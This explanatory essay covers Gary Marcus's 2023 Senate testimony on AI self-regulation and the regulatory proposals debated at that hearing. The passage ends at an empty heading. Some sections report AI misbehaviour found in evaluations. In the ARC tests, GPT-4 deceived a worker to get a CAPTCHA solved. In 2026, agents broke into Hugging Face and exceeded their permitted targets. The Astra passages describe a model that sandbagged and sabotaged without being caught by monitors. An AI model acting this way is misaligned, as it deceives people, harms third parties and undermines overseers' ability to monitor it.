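# Gary Marcus's 2023 Senate testimony that Big Tech's plan for AI "boils down to 'Trust us'"

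## The hearing of 16 May 2023 and the exact words

On 16 May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee that the big technology companies' preferred plan for artificial intelligence "boils down to 'Trust us.'" The other two witnesses at the hearing, which was about how the government should oversee AI, were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM. Marcus's sentence summarizes his case against self-regulation, in which companies set, apply and check their own safety rules and no outside body can compel them.

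The hearing took place during the first rush of public interest in generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), S. Hrg. 118-037. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened by playing a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. Software trained on his speeches had cloned the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal asked the room to imagine the same tools producing an endorsement of Vladimir Putin or of a Ukrainian surrender. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, said that nobody could have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet reached the public. He wondered whether it would turn out more like the printing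 press or the atom bomb.

Senators repeatedly expressed regret about social media. Blumenthal said Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to do better with AI. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, pointed out that it had approved four bills on the abuse of children online only the week before, after almost two decades of delay. He also brought up Section 230, the US legal provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Durbin said Congress had wanted to give a young industry breathing space, and when he added that he was not sure he was happy with the outcome, Altman replied, "Me, either."

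Blumenthal and Hawley meant the hearing to be the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI". The series continued on 25 July, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified before the same subcommittee (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023).

### The three witnesses

According to TechCrunch, which interviewed Marcus that week, the senators concentrated on Altman for much of a session that lasted more than three hours. His company had made widely discussed products, and Blumenthal told him the subcommittee had wanted him there because he had spoken openly about the pitfalls of AI as well as its promise. In his opening statement, Altman said OpenAI had spent over six months testing GPT-4 before release. He also suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability.

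Montgomery spoke for IBM, an older company that sells technology to other firms and not to consumers. She chaired its internal AI Ethics Board and sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President. She argued for "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI, according to their risk, rather than the technology itself.

Marcus, who sat between them, was the only witness who did not represent a large company. He was an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, and Blumenthal introduced him as a scientist known for his challenges to contemporary AI. He had also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and then Robust.AI, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

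Marcus's scepticism about chatbots grew out of his academic work. As a doctoral student under the psychologist Steven Pinker, he studied why children say "goed" for "went", and whether neural networks, the forerunners of today's chatbots, learn such things as people do. In a 2024 interview, Hendrix's *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, Marcus said his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* had predicted "hallucination", the tendency of these systems to make things up. Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, calls him one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI.

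Some of that scepticism is now out of date. Marcus told the senators that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, might be 50 years away, and in 2024 he told Hendrix that current systems "just don't reason very well". In November 2026 mathematicians criticised him for spreading a debunked attack on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic researcher had produced the proof with the company's Claude model, and proof-checking software had verified it.

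### Sydney and the turn to policy

Early in 2023 Marcus moved from criticising the technology to campaigning over how governments should handle it. He told Hendrix that his view of the industry soured after ChatGPT became unexpectedly popular, and he gave Microsoft as his example of what went wrong. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, then withdrew it in less than a day after users provoked it into spouting Nazi slogans. In February 2023 Microsoft, by then an investor in OpenAI, launched a chatbot inside its Bing search engine. Microsoft kept this one on the market even after the chatbot, using its internal codename, Sydney, declared its love for the *New York Times* writer Kevin Roose and urged him to get a divorce.

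Microsoft did rein the chatbot in. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reproduced a summary of the new limits from 17 February: five exchanges per conversation, 50 messages a day and no chats about Bing's AI itself. Kahn (2023) explained in *ChatGPT's inaccuracies are causing real harm* that Microsoft wanted to stop conversations from veering into the Sydney persona. Marcus dismissed such fixes as "a few band-aids".

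He also argued that Microsoft had been warned. His piece *What did they know, and when did they know it?* traces a timeline from Tay through the company's Responsible AI Standard of June 2022 to an essay of 2 February 2023 by its president, Brad Smith, on building AI responsibly. It ends with a post on Microsoft's own support forum from November 2022, more than two months before the launch, that described the same sort of behaviour. Fortune (2023) traced the post to a user in India, who reported that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". The magazine could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, based on earlier models that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. This is good evidence that the company had tested a forerunner in public, but weaker evidence about what the people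 who approved the launch knew, since they may not have read the post.

That same month, Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, wrote a policy essay, *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, that opens with the episode. The essay describes a product that was received enthusiastically and within a week was making headlines for threats to harm and blackmail its users. In late March Marcus signed an open letter that called for a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He wrote that he had no hand in drafting the letter and doubted that anyone could tell which systems counted as more powerful, but that he supported its spirit. By early May, *How Do We Ensure an A.I. Future That Allows for Human Thriving?* in the *New York Times Magazine* was describing him as one of the most prominent and critical voices in the debate.

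### Where the line falls

Marcus gave his opening statement last. He said he came as a scientist, a founder of AI companies and someone who "genuinely loves AI" but was increasingly worried. In the first half of the statement, he listed dangers, including persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale, chatbots that shape opinions without people noticing, a false accusation of sexual harassment against a law professor, and an early software agent with direct access to the internet. He then said that everyone more or less agreed that AI systems should be transparent, protective of privacy, free of bias and above all safe. He said current systems did not meet that description.

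In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Marcus then says that "we cannot remotely guarantee that they're safe" and that hope is not enough. He continues, "The Big Tech companies' preferred plan boils down to 'Trust us.'" He asks why anyone should, calls the sums of money at stake "mindboggling", and adds, "Missions drift." He then uses OpenAI's history as an illustration. In context, the "Trust us" sentence is about what assurance the public has when nobody can guarantee that the systems are safe.

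People who quote the passage may have seen slightly different versions of it. The official volume carries a 2024 printing date, so early quotations had to come from other sources. On the day of the hearing, the website Tech Policy Press published a rush transcript, Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), with a warning to check quotations against the video. The transcript contains two slips in this passage. *TIME* magazine also printed the speech, as Marcus's *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*.

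| Text | How the line opens | The question after it | The remark about missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee, official record | "The Big Tech companies' preferred plan" | "But why should we?" | "Missions drift." |
| Marcus, in *TIME* | "The big tech companies' preferred plan" | "Why should we?" | "And missions drift." |
| Hendrix, rush transcript | "The big tech company's preferred plan" | "But why should we?" | "Emissions drift" |

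The important slip is the singular "company's". Because Altman was sitting next to Marcus, it could suggest that Marcus meant a single firm.

### What he said and what he only wrote

As witnesses at Senate hearings usually do, Marcus submitted a longer written statement and spoke from a shorter one. The committee printed the longer statement as a submission for the record in the same volume as the transcript. His testimony therefore has three main versions: the speech, the longer written statement and the text in *TIME*.

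*TIME* presented its text as the remarks Marcus delivered, and it makes the same argument in the same order and in nearly the same words. The differences look like changes he made while speaking from a script. At the hearing, Marcus called for scientists to evaluate AI products before release as well as after, then added, "I'm glad that Sam mentioned that", referring to Altman's opening statement a few minutes earlier. That remark is missing from *TIME*. Marcus also softened his ending. He said the effects of today's choices would last for decades, "maybe even centuries", and that the bipartisan mood gave him "some hope". The *TIME* version omits "maybe" and "some".

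The written testimony departs further from both. It alone includes a hoax news story, written by GPT-4, in which leaked documents reveal that extraterrestrials secretly manipulate the Senate. It is also the only version in which Marcus discusses OpenAI's statements about independent audits, which are checks by people the company does not control, and the only one in which he writes, "We have to stop letting them set all the rules." That sentence is blunter than anything he said aloud about the companies' role. Anyone who quotes it alongside "Trust us" should say that it comes from the written text and "Trust us" from the speech.

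At least one news report mixed up the versions. Torres wrote in *OpenAI CEO Testifies on AI Safety and Ethics at US Senate Hearing* that Marcus "began his testimony" with the alien story. In the official transcript, he begins by thanking the senators and calling the meeting historic, and his opening statement does not mention the aliens.

Several senators sent the witnesses questions after the hearing, and Marcus (2023) answered them in *Replies to Senate Queries*, which sometimes circulates with these documents. The replies include his views on copyright, which he regarded as a moral choice about how to structure society. They are part of the printed record, but he wrote them on 13 June, four weeks after he testified.

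### Three easy misreadings

Marcus aimed the line at "the Big Tech companies" as a group and did not name Altman in that passage. He criticised OpenAI immediately afterwards, but also brought up Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. His only reference to Altman in the opening statement was the friendly aside about testing before release. The two men clashed more directly later, when Marcus told the senators that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

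The quotation marks around "Trust us" can also mislead. The phrase is Marcus's summary of the companies' position, and he did not attribute it to any executive or document. Neither company witness had used it in an opening statement. Montgomery came closest when she said that society "grants our license to operate" and that IBM must build public trust. But she described trust as something a company has to earn, and in the same statement she asked Congress for rules.

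In the speech that contains the line, Marcus said that government obviously had to be involved, and he made two specific suggestions. He said that independent scientists should have access to AI systems before wide release, as part of a safety evaluation resembling a clinical trial, and that the world might ultimately also need something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, for AI safety. He suggested a new US regulator only later, during questioning, when Durbin asked which existing part of the government could respond to the challenge Marcus had laid down. Marcus said that the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission could help in some ways, but that the country probably needed "a Cabinet-level organization" for AI.

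## Why Marcus said the companies should not police themselves

Marcus's argument holds even if the companies are honest. He made five claims: nobody can guarantee that the systems are safe, since even their makers do not fully understand them; vast sums of money are at stake; companies drift from their missions; OpenAI had not kept its promise of outside checks; and social media showed the harm of waiting. The lack of a guarantee and the money matter most to the argument. If nobody can prove a system safe, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and a company that profits from releasing the system is a poor choice of judge. The claim about drifting missions addresses the objection that some companies can be trusted to put safety first. The complaint about outside checks is an example that the argument does not need. Social media is a reason to act soon, whatever form the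 action takes.

### What nobody could guarantee

Marcus's doubts were partly technical. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that developers do not know how to build a system that understands harm in general. They collect examples that people have labelled as harmful and check whether new material resembles them, so a harm unlike any of the examples can go undetected. In his written answers in June, Marcus added that nobody could predict precisely what the systems would do. He also wrote that he saw no immediate way to guarantee that chatbots would be safe for teenagers, and that age limits were worth considering.

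OpenAI had already conceded some of this. In the system card, a safety report attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it described its safeguards as limited and in some cases "brittle". It also reported that, after months of work, the version it released scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model on a test of avoiding false statements about the world.

Marcus also objected that outsiders could not check such results properly, because OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on. "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not," he told Hawley. A test score means little if the questions were in the training data. OpenAI checked for this and found 39% of its questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, in the training data. It estimated that GPT-4 would have scored 169 on the unseen questions alone, compared with 163 on the whole test, and concluded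 that the overlap made little difference on most exams. That may well be right, but only someone with access to the training data could confirm it.

### The money and the race

Profits can distort the judgement of people who mean well. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to act once climate change becomes a crisis. It raises the possibility that the oil company's profits would bias even honest executives towards waiting for conclusive proof that never comes.

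Marcus also told the senators that competition between search engines had forced Alphabet to rush out products and pay less attention to safety. OpenAI had already raised the same worry in its Charter, which said the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building such a system first. But such a promise binds only the company that makes it, and a careful company can still lose ground to a careless one. This is probably the best reason to want common rules even if every chief executive is sincere.

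The comparison with social media supports Marcus's case less strongly. He said that governments had acted too slowly on social media and that many bad decisions "got locked in". At a later hearing of the same subcommittee, Blumenthal drew a stronger lesson: "don't trust big tech" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Altman had objected in 2023 that the comparison was misleading because ChatGPT is a tool that people use alone, and they can check and change its output. He had a point about how the products work, but the harm from waiting to regulate depends only on whether early choices are hard to undo.

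### OpenAI's drifting mission

Marcus's main example was OpenAI. He quoted its founding aim of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reproduced the statement from OpenAI's website when the organisation began, and Marcus's quotation differs only in saying "AI" where the original had "digital intelligence". OpenAI was then a nonprofit, with Elon Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among its backers.

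In 2019 OpenAI said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, more than it had planned at the start, so it created what it called a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit. By the time of the hearing, Marcus said, OpenAI was "largely beholden to Microsoft", its largest investor.

Marcus's word "beholden" described OpenAI's commercial dependence on Microsoft, which did not legally control the company. Altman told the same hearing that a nonprofit governed OpenAI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, said that the cap on returns was meant to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous, and that the nonprofit could override any commercial interest. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman,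 but it took him back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and a large stake, and initially committed $25 billion to health and to helping society cope with AI. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns, which removed one of the two safeguards OpenAI had offered in early 2023. OpenAI still has its mission, but it is no longer free from the need for financial return, as its founders had intended it to be, and this change supports Marcus's example on that point.

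### The dispute over audits

OpenAI also wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was important that "efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". It promised to say more later that year, and added that independent review might at some point be important even before training began. Marcus agreed with the recommendation in his written testimony, but said that to his knowledge OpenAI had not submitted to such audits. Altman told the senators in his opening statement that before releasing any new system OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits".

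These statements seem to contradict each other, though much depends on what counts as an audit. Altman was more careful in his next sentence, which was about GPT-4 in particular. He listed evaluations, tests of dangerous capabilities and "external red teaming", in which outsiders attack a system to find its flaws, but did not mention audits.

The system card supports the narrower description. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. It eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and later versions with some safeguards, and their findings led to changes. OpenAI chose the experts itself, acknowledged that its choices introduced biases, and wrote that the exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

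The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The tasks included setting up a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. In one test, the model told a worker it was a person with poor eyesight to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves. But OpenAI had not let ARC fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and ARC never had the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with fine-tuning, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" about the released model.

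Outsiders did substantial work on GPT-4 before its release, so Marcus's complaint is wrong if it means that there were no outside checks. But an audit normally examines the version the public will get, with enough access to reach a conclusion, and by OpenAI's own account the work on GPT-4's most dangerous abilities fell short of that. Marcus's complaint was closer to the truth than Altman's general statement, though Altman also told Senator John Kennedy that he would require independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the regulator. Altman's support for compulsory checks has varied. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes a summary of his 2025 testimony in which he called rules requiring developers to vet systems before release "disastrous", whereas OpenAI's *AI policy window* calls for mandatory national regulation with independent assessment.

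### What if the company means it?

The case for trusting a company like OpenAI was stronger than Marcus's one-line summary suggests. Altman testified that he had no equity in it. OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for more than six months after training, though it could have profited from releasing it sooner, and he said that it was not then training GPT-5. He also argued that releasing AI systems while they are still weak is safer because it gives people and institutions time to find the faults and work out what rules they need. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well.

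Late in the hearing, Marcus, who was sitting near Altman, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" in a way that television did not convey. When Senator Cory Booker later asked about the power of a few large companies, Marcus said that Altman's values had become clear that day, but that "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them".

The reasoning is sound, though the wording was a little loose, since nobody can simply buy a nonprofit as they would an ordinary company. A chief executive's good intentions may not last if he leaves or changes his mind, or if investors demand something new, but a regulator's powers remain in all these cases.

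By 2026 Marcus no longer gave Altman this credit. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Altman could not be trusted and suggested that an outsider might need to take control of OpenAI. This case is more dramatic but weaker, because if Altman is the problem, replacing him would solve it. The argument Marcus made in 2023 applies to any company under the same pressures, including one with a better leader.

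### The companies' record in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The outside evaluator METR later investigated. Marcus was fairly restrained in a post about the break-in, noting that OpenAI had run the test without some of the safeguards in its public products and that with them the incident might well not have happened. The break-in is therefore poor evidence about what ordinary users were getting, but it is better evidence about self-regulation, because OpenAI designed the test and chose the precautions, and another organisation suffered the consequences. In the same post Marcus relayed a report from the journalist Shakeel Hashim that OpenAI had known for weeks about a separate incident in which its agents took over a German website, and had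 kept it quiet. If the report is right, that bears even more directly on trust, because outsiders cannot judge a company's safety record if it hides incidents from them.

Marcus's most specific charge that September concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) responded to television clips of Altman and of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. He wrote that he wished giant corporations would police themselves and hold products back until they were safe. But he said OpenAI was burning cash and had released Astra even though it was "less monitorable than its predecessor and hence likely less safe". He compared relying on the companies to asking cigarette companies to make their own safety decisions.

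Monitorability is how easily people or software can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease "substantial".

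The rest of OpenAI's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also used lessons from the Hugging Face break-in to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48% of cases without the usual safeguards, and Astra in none. The company added monitoring for misbehaviour wherever outside customers let Astra use tools.

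Marcus was right that OpenAI had knowingly released a less monitorable model, but that alone does not show that Astra is "likely less safe". Astra appears to misbehave less often and to be harder to catch when it does. These findings are hard to weigh against each other, because a model that hides misbehaviour better may also look better in tests. A LessWrong review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, accepts most of OpenAI's main safety claims but argues that some of the apparently good behaviour could be a warning sign. Marcus's aside that Astra "seems" to have been involved in the Hugging Face attack is even weaker, since he gave no evidence for it in the post.

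The cigarette comparison is only partly right, because OpenAI has a similar incentive to play down risks but published the unflattering result itself, on the day of release. OpenAI also did not make the decision to release the model entirely on its own. Marcus noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said the White House vetted and approved the model. Marcus complained that nobody outside knew what the White House had checked.

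OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down in 2026 without a law requiring it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), along with new safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

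These examples show that companies sometimes give up speed for safety, contrary to a cynical reading of "Trust us", but they don't refute Marcus's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to stop, for how long and what would count as a fix, and neither could make its rivals do the same. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

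### Is AI still inherently unreliable?

Marcus ended his list of dangers in 2023 with the "inherent unreliability" of AI, and this premise has held up least well. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quoted results from the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test, in which a model has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. Astra beat human performance on 96% of the levels. Its overall score was 63%, or 99% when new software connected the model to the test, so the result depended heavily on the setup.

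Marcus has changed his view somewhat. He called Astra impressive and said it vindicated his long campaign for systems that build explicit, symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust that ability would be, and he was disappointed that outsiders still knew so little about how the system worked. He also suspected that Astra would have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world and would do best where answers can be checked. That was a guess made on the day of release, and one test cannot settle the matter either way. But such progress makes it harder to argue that the unreliability is inherent.

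His case against self-regulation doesn't depend on AI being unreliable. A reliable system can still be dangerous, as the July break-in suggests. The agents caused harm because they were good at getting into other people's computers. OpenAI now says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

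## What Marcus wanted instead, and the alternatives put to him

Marcus wanted a government regulator that could examine an AI system before its public release and recall it if it caused trouble. He described this scheme piecemeal, in answers to different senators in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, and added detail in his written replies of 13 June 2023.

### A regulator modelled on the FDA

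Marcus told Durbin he wanted a Cabinet-level organisation because AI posed many risks, there was too much information to keep up with, and the work would take technical expertise and coordination. In June he added that the new agency should coordinate the existing ones and look for gaps in the law.

Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold in the United States. He wanted AI developers to submit a safety case explaining why a system's benefits outweighed its harms. Scientifically qualified outsiders would review it, much as academics review each other's papers, and could demand more data or safeguards.

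Only large releases would face this scrutiny. A small research trial might only need to be registered. Marcus told Hawley that his concern was deployment to "let's say, 100 million people" without any external review. He later suggested that a company could first release a product to a million or 10 million people and find the problems before they spread. He did not say exactly how many users a release should have before it needs the full review.

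The agency would also monitor products after release and have the authority to recall them. In his written answers, Marcus asked for audits for problems such as bias and medical misinformation. He told Blumenthal that an enforcement arm should be able to inspect models and their training data and run its own tests, though the public need not see everything. For copyright, he wanted government inspectors to be able to ask whether a particular artwork was in a system's training set, and he wanted the companies to pay for the inspections.

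Marcus also wanted a global body, but his descriptions of it differed. His example in the opening statement was CERN, which does research and has no regulatory role, while the international agency he had proposed in *The Economist* that April would coordinate policy. He thought companies might support the agency because training a separate model to suit each country's rules would be expensive and wasteful. When Durbin asked how such a body could get authority over everyone, Marcus said the question was probably above his pay grade. Altman answered more fully, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and arguing that the supply chain for advanced chips gave the United States the leverage to set standards that other countries would have to follow.

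Marcus said more than once that he was not an expert in designing agencies, and he offered the FDA's organisation chart only as a starting point for discussion. A Cabinet-level regulator would be independent of the companies but not of the White House, because the president appoints the heads of Cabinet departments and can dismiss them. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont preferred an independent commission like those Congress had created for the railroads and Wall Street, a form lawmakers have traditionally used to limit presidential control.

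### How the scheme would have handled Auto-GPT

Marcus gave Hirono an example of a product that frightened him. In spring 2023 OpenAI released plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use outside services. By his account, the release led within weeks to Auto-GPT, open-source software from another developer that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. He feared it would create cybersecurity risks.

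Under his scheme, OpenAI would first have registered a small trial of the plugins. Before offering them to all its users, it would have filed a safety case explaining what the plugins allowed ChatGPT to do, how people might misuse them and its test results. The outside reviewers might then have asked whether someone could connect the system to other software and let it act without a person approving each step. If they found OpenAI's answers weak, they could have demanded more tests or tighter limits. OpenAI might then have released the plugins to a million people, and later to 10 million, while the agency watched for problems.

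If Auto-GPT had appeared at that stage, the agency could have ordered OpenAI to withdraw or restrict the plugins. Recalling Auto-GPT itself would have been harder, since anyone can keep a copy of open-source software. But Auto-GPT relied on access to OpenAI's models over the internet, so the agency could have told OpenAI to cut it off. That would not have worked against a version that ran on a freely downloadable model.

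The example also shows a problem with counting users. Auto-GPT was a small project that might never have come near 100 million users, so it might have needed only registration. Yet Marcus said an external agency should want reassurance before anyone released such a product. The number of users indicates how far ordinary errors and bad advice can spread, but it is a poor measure of what a few people, or the system itself, could do with dangerous abilities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a company test, so a threshold based on public users would not have covered them.

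### Altman's licences for the most capable systems

Altman's proposal dealt with that problem better, because it depended on what a system could do. He told Kennedy he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability and revoke the licence if necessary. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including one like ARC's test of whether a model could copy itself, and independent auditors would check the results.

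Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman where the line should fall. Altman said the easiest measure would be the computing power used to build a model, though the threshold would have to change as methods became more efficient. He preferred to define the dangerous abilities directly, and suggested two: manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers working below the line would face lighter rules.

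Capability is a sensible trigger, but it is hard to measure. A model has to be tested before anyone knows which rules apply to it, and if the developer does the testing, the public again has to trust the company. Altman's first example was also awkward for him because he had told Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, which suggests that GPT-4 might already have met the threshold. But he told Hirono that licensing was not meant for what current models could do. His plan would have exempted OpenAI's existing products for the time being, whereas Marcus wanted outside review of anything used as widely as ChatGPT.

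The two men otherwise agreed on much. When Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, both supported it. A regulator could also use both of their thresholds, reviewing systems that were either very capable or very widely used.

### Montgomery's rules for particular uses

Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary. One model can have many uses, some trivial and some dangerous, and she wanted rules at the point where "technology meets society". Congress would define the high-risk uses. Companies would have to assess how their systems performed in those uses, including whether the systems were biased, and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. Existing regulators would enforce the rules in their own fields.

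This plan had the advantage of speed. Montgomery told Senator Chris Coons of Delaware that she did not want to slow down regulation of the risks people already faced. She also pointed out that companies are already responsible for discrimination in lending or hiring, whether or not they used AI to make the decision. Marcus accepted part of this approach. When Blumenthal asked about the highest-risk areas, Marcus called for tight regulation of chatbots that give medical advice or act as substitute therapists.

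But regulating a general-purpose system only by its uses is difficult. Hirono observed that the same tool could write a joke or produce something resembling election fraud. The developer may not know which uses will be dangerous, and by the time a regulator finds out, millions of people may have the tool. Coons added that existing regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed.

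She went further with Booker, who reminded her that several federal agencies regulate cars. He asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, and she replied, "Oh, absolutely." When he asked if Congress should work out the right agency, she said it should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology and to understand emerging risks, and concluded, "So, yes." This was a real concession on monitoring, but she was still talking about regulating uses and did not endorse Marcus's general review before release. Earlier she had told Graham only that some tools might need a licence.

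### Hawley's right to sue

Hawley doubted that any agency would work. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, proposing a federal private right of action for people harmed by generative AI against the company responsible. They could bring evidence of medical or election misinformation to court, alone or in class actions.

If companies were liable for the harm their AI caused, Congress would not have to predict every danger, and the people who had been hurt would not have to wait for a regulator to act. A company that expected to pay for the damage would also have a reason to prevent it. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar case in a blog post answering the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who worries that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to enforce liability consistently. The institute argues that Frazier understates both the limits of federal regulation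 and the unique advantages of liability.

Marcus said Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy but would be too slow, since a case could take a decade or more. Hawley asked if he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. He also said that existing law had no good way to deal with billions of pieces of misinformation as a whole, and that nobody was sure whether Section 230 protected AI companies.

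Hawley answered the concern about speed well, saying that the threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour long before a verdict. He also said Congress could easily settle the question about Section 230. His plan is weaker when the harm is spread thinly over many people or nobody can trace it to one system. It is weakest for a disaster so large that the company could not pay. In his written answers, Marcus addressed the tracing problem by asking for licensing and watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-made material), so that victims could find out whose system had harmed them.

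Marcus (2026) returned to his exchange with Hawley three years later in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, his 17 September response to the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks. In an interview that Sacks shared, Lonsdale had attacked regulation but called for AI companies to be liable for damage. Marcus agreed about liability but said it was no argument against regulation, and pointed out that aviation has both. He reprinted the exchange from a rush transcript that runs Hawley's question and Altman's reply together, so Hawley seems to ask, "Can't people sue us?"

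Marcus was right that liability and regulation are compatible. He had told Hawley in 2023 that he was not asking to rule out litigation, and by the time of the new post, according to Marcus, Hawley supported both. But Marcus went too far in the post when he wrote that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation. Clear safety standards would help a court decide whether a company had been careless, but courts can often judge that without them.

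### Capture, small firms and money

Hawley's other argument, that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", applies to both Marcus's proposed agency and Altman's. Marcus had raised the same danger when Welch asked what could go wrong. He worried that the government might appear to act while nothing changed, and that the rules might be so burdensome that only big companies could meet them. Altman also said a burden OpenAI could handle might crush a smaller firm, and that heavy regulation could let China or another country move ahead.

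At the hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend people who were. The offer was not improper, and the companies do employ many of the people who understand these systems. But regulatory capture can begin this way, because a regulator that depends on the industry to choose its staff will struggle to stay independent.

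Marcus's scheme would partly protect against overburdening small developers and against industry influence over the regulator. Small trials would require only registration, which would spare most start-ups and researchers the cost of a full review. Outside scientists could challenge a regulator that had grown too friendly with the companies, provided the scientists did not depend on those companies for money or access.

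The scheme dealt less well with Blumenthal's objection. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He thought government regulation had produced about five failures for every success, and he included the FDA, Marcus's model, in that criticism. Marcus had already agreed that an agency would need a lot of expertise, and had proposed meetings with people who knew how to build one. But he did not say how it would compete with the companies for scientists. If it could not, its reviewers might have the legal power to reject a safety case but lack the knowledge to find its flaws.

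### The "voluntary" review of 2026

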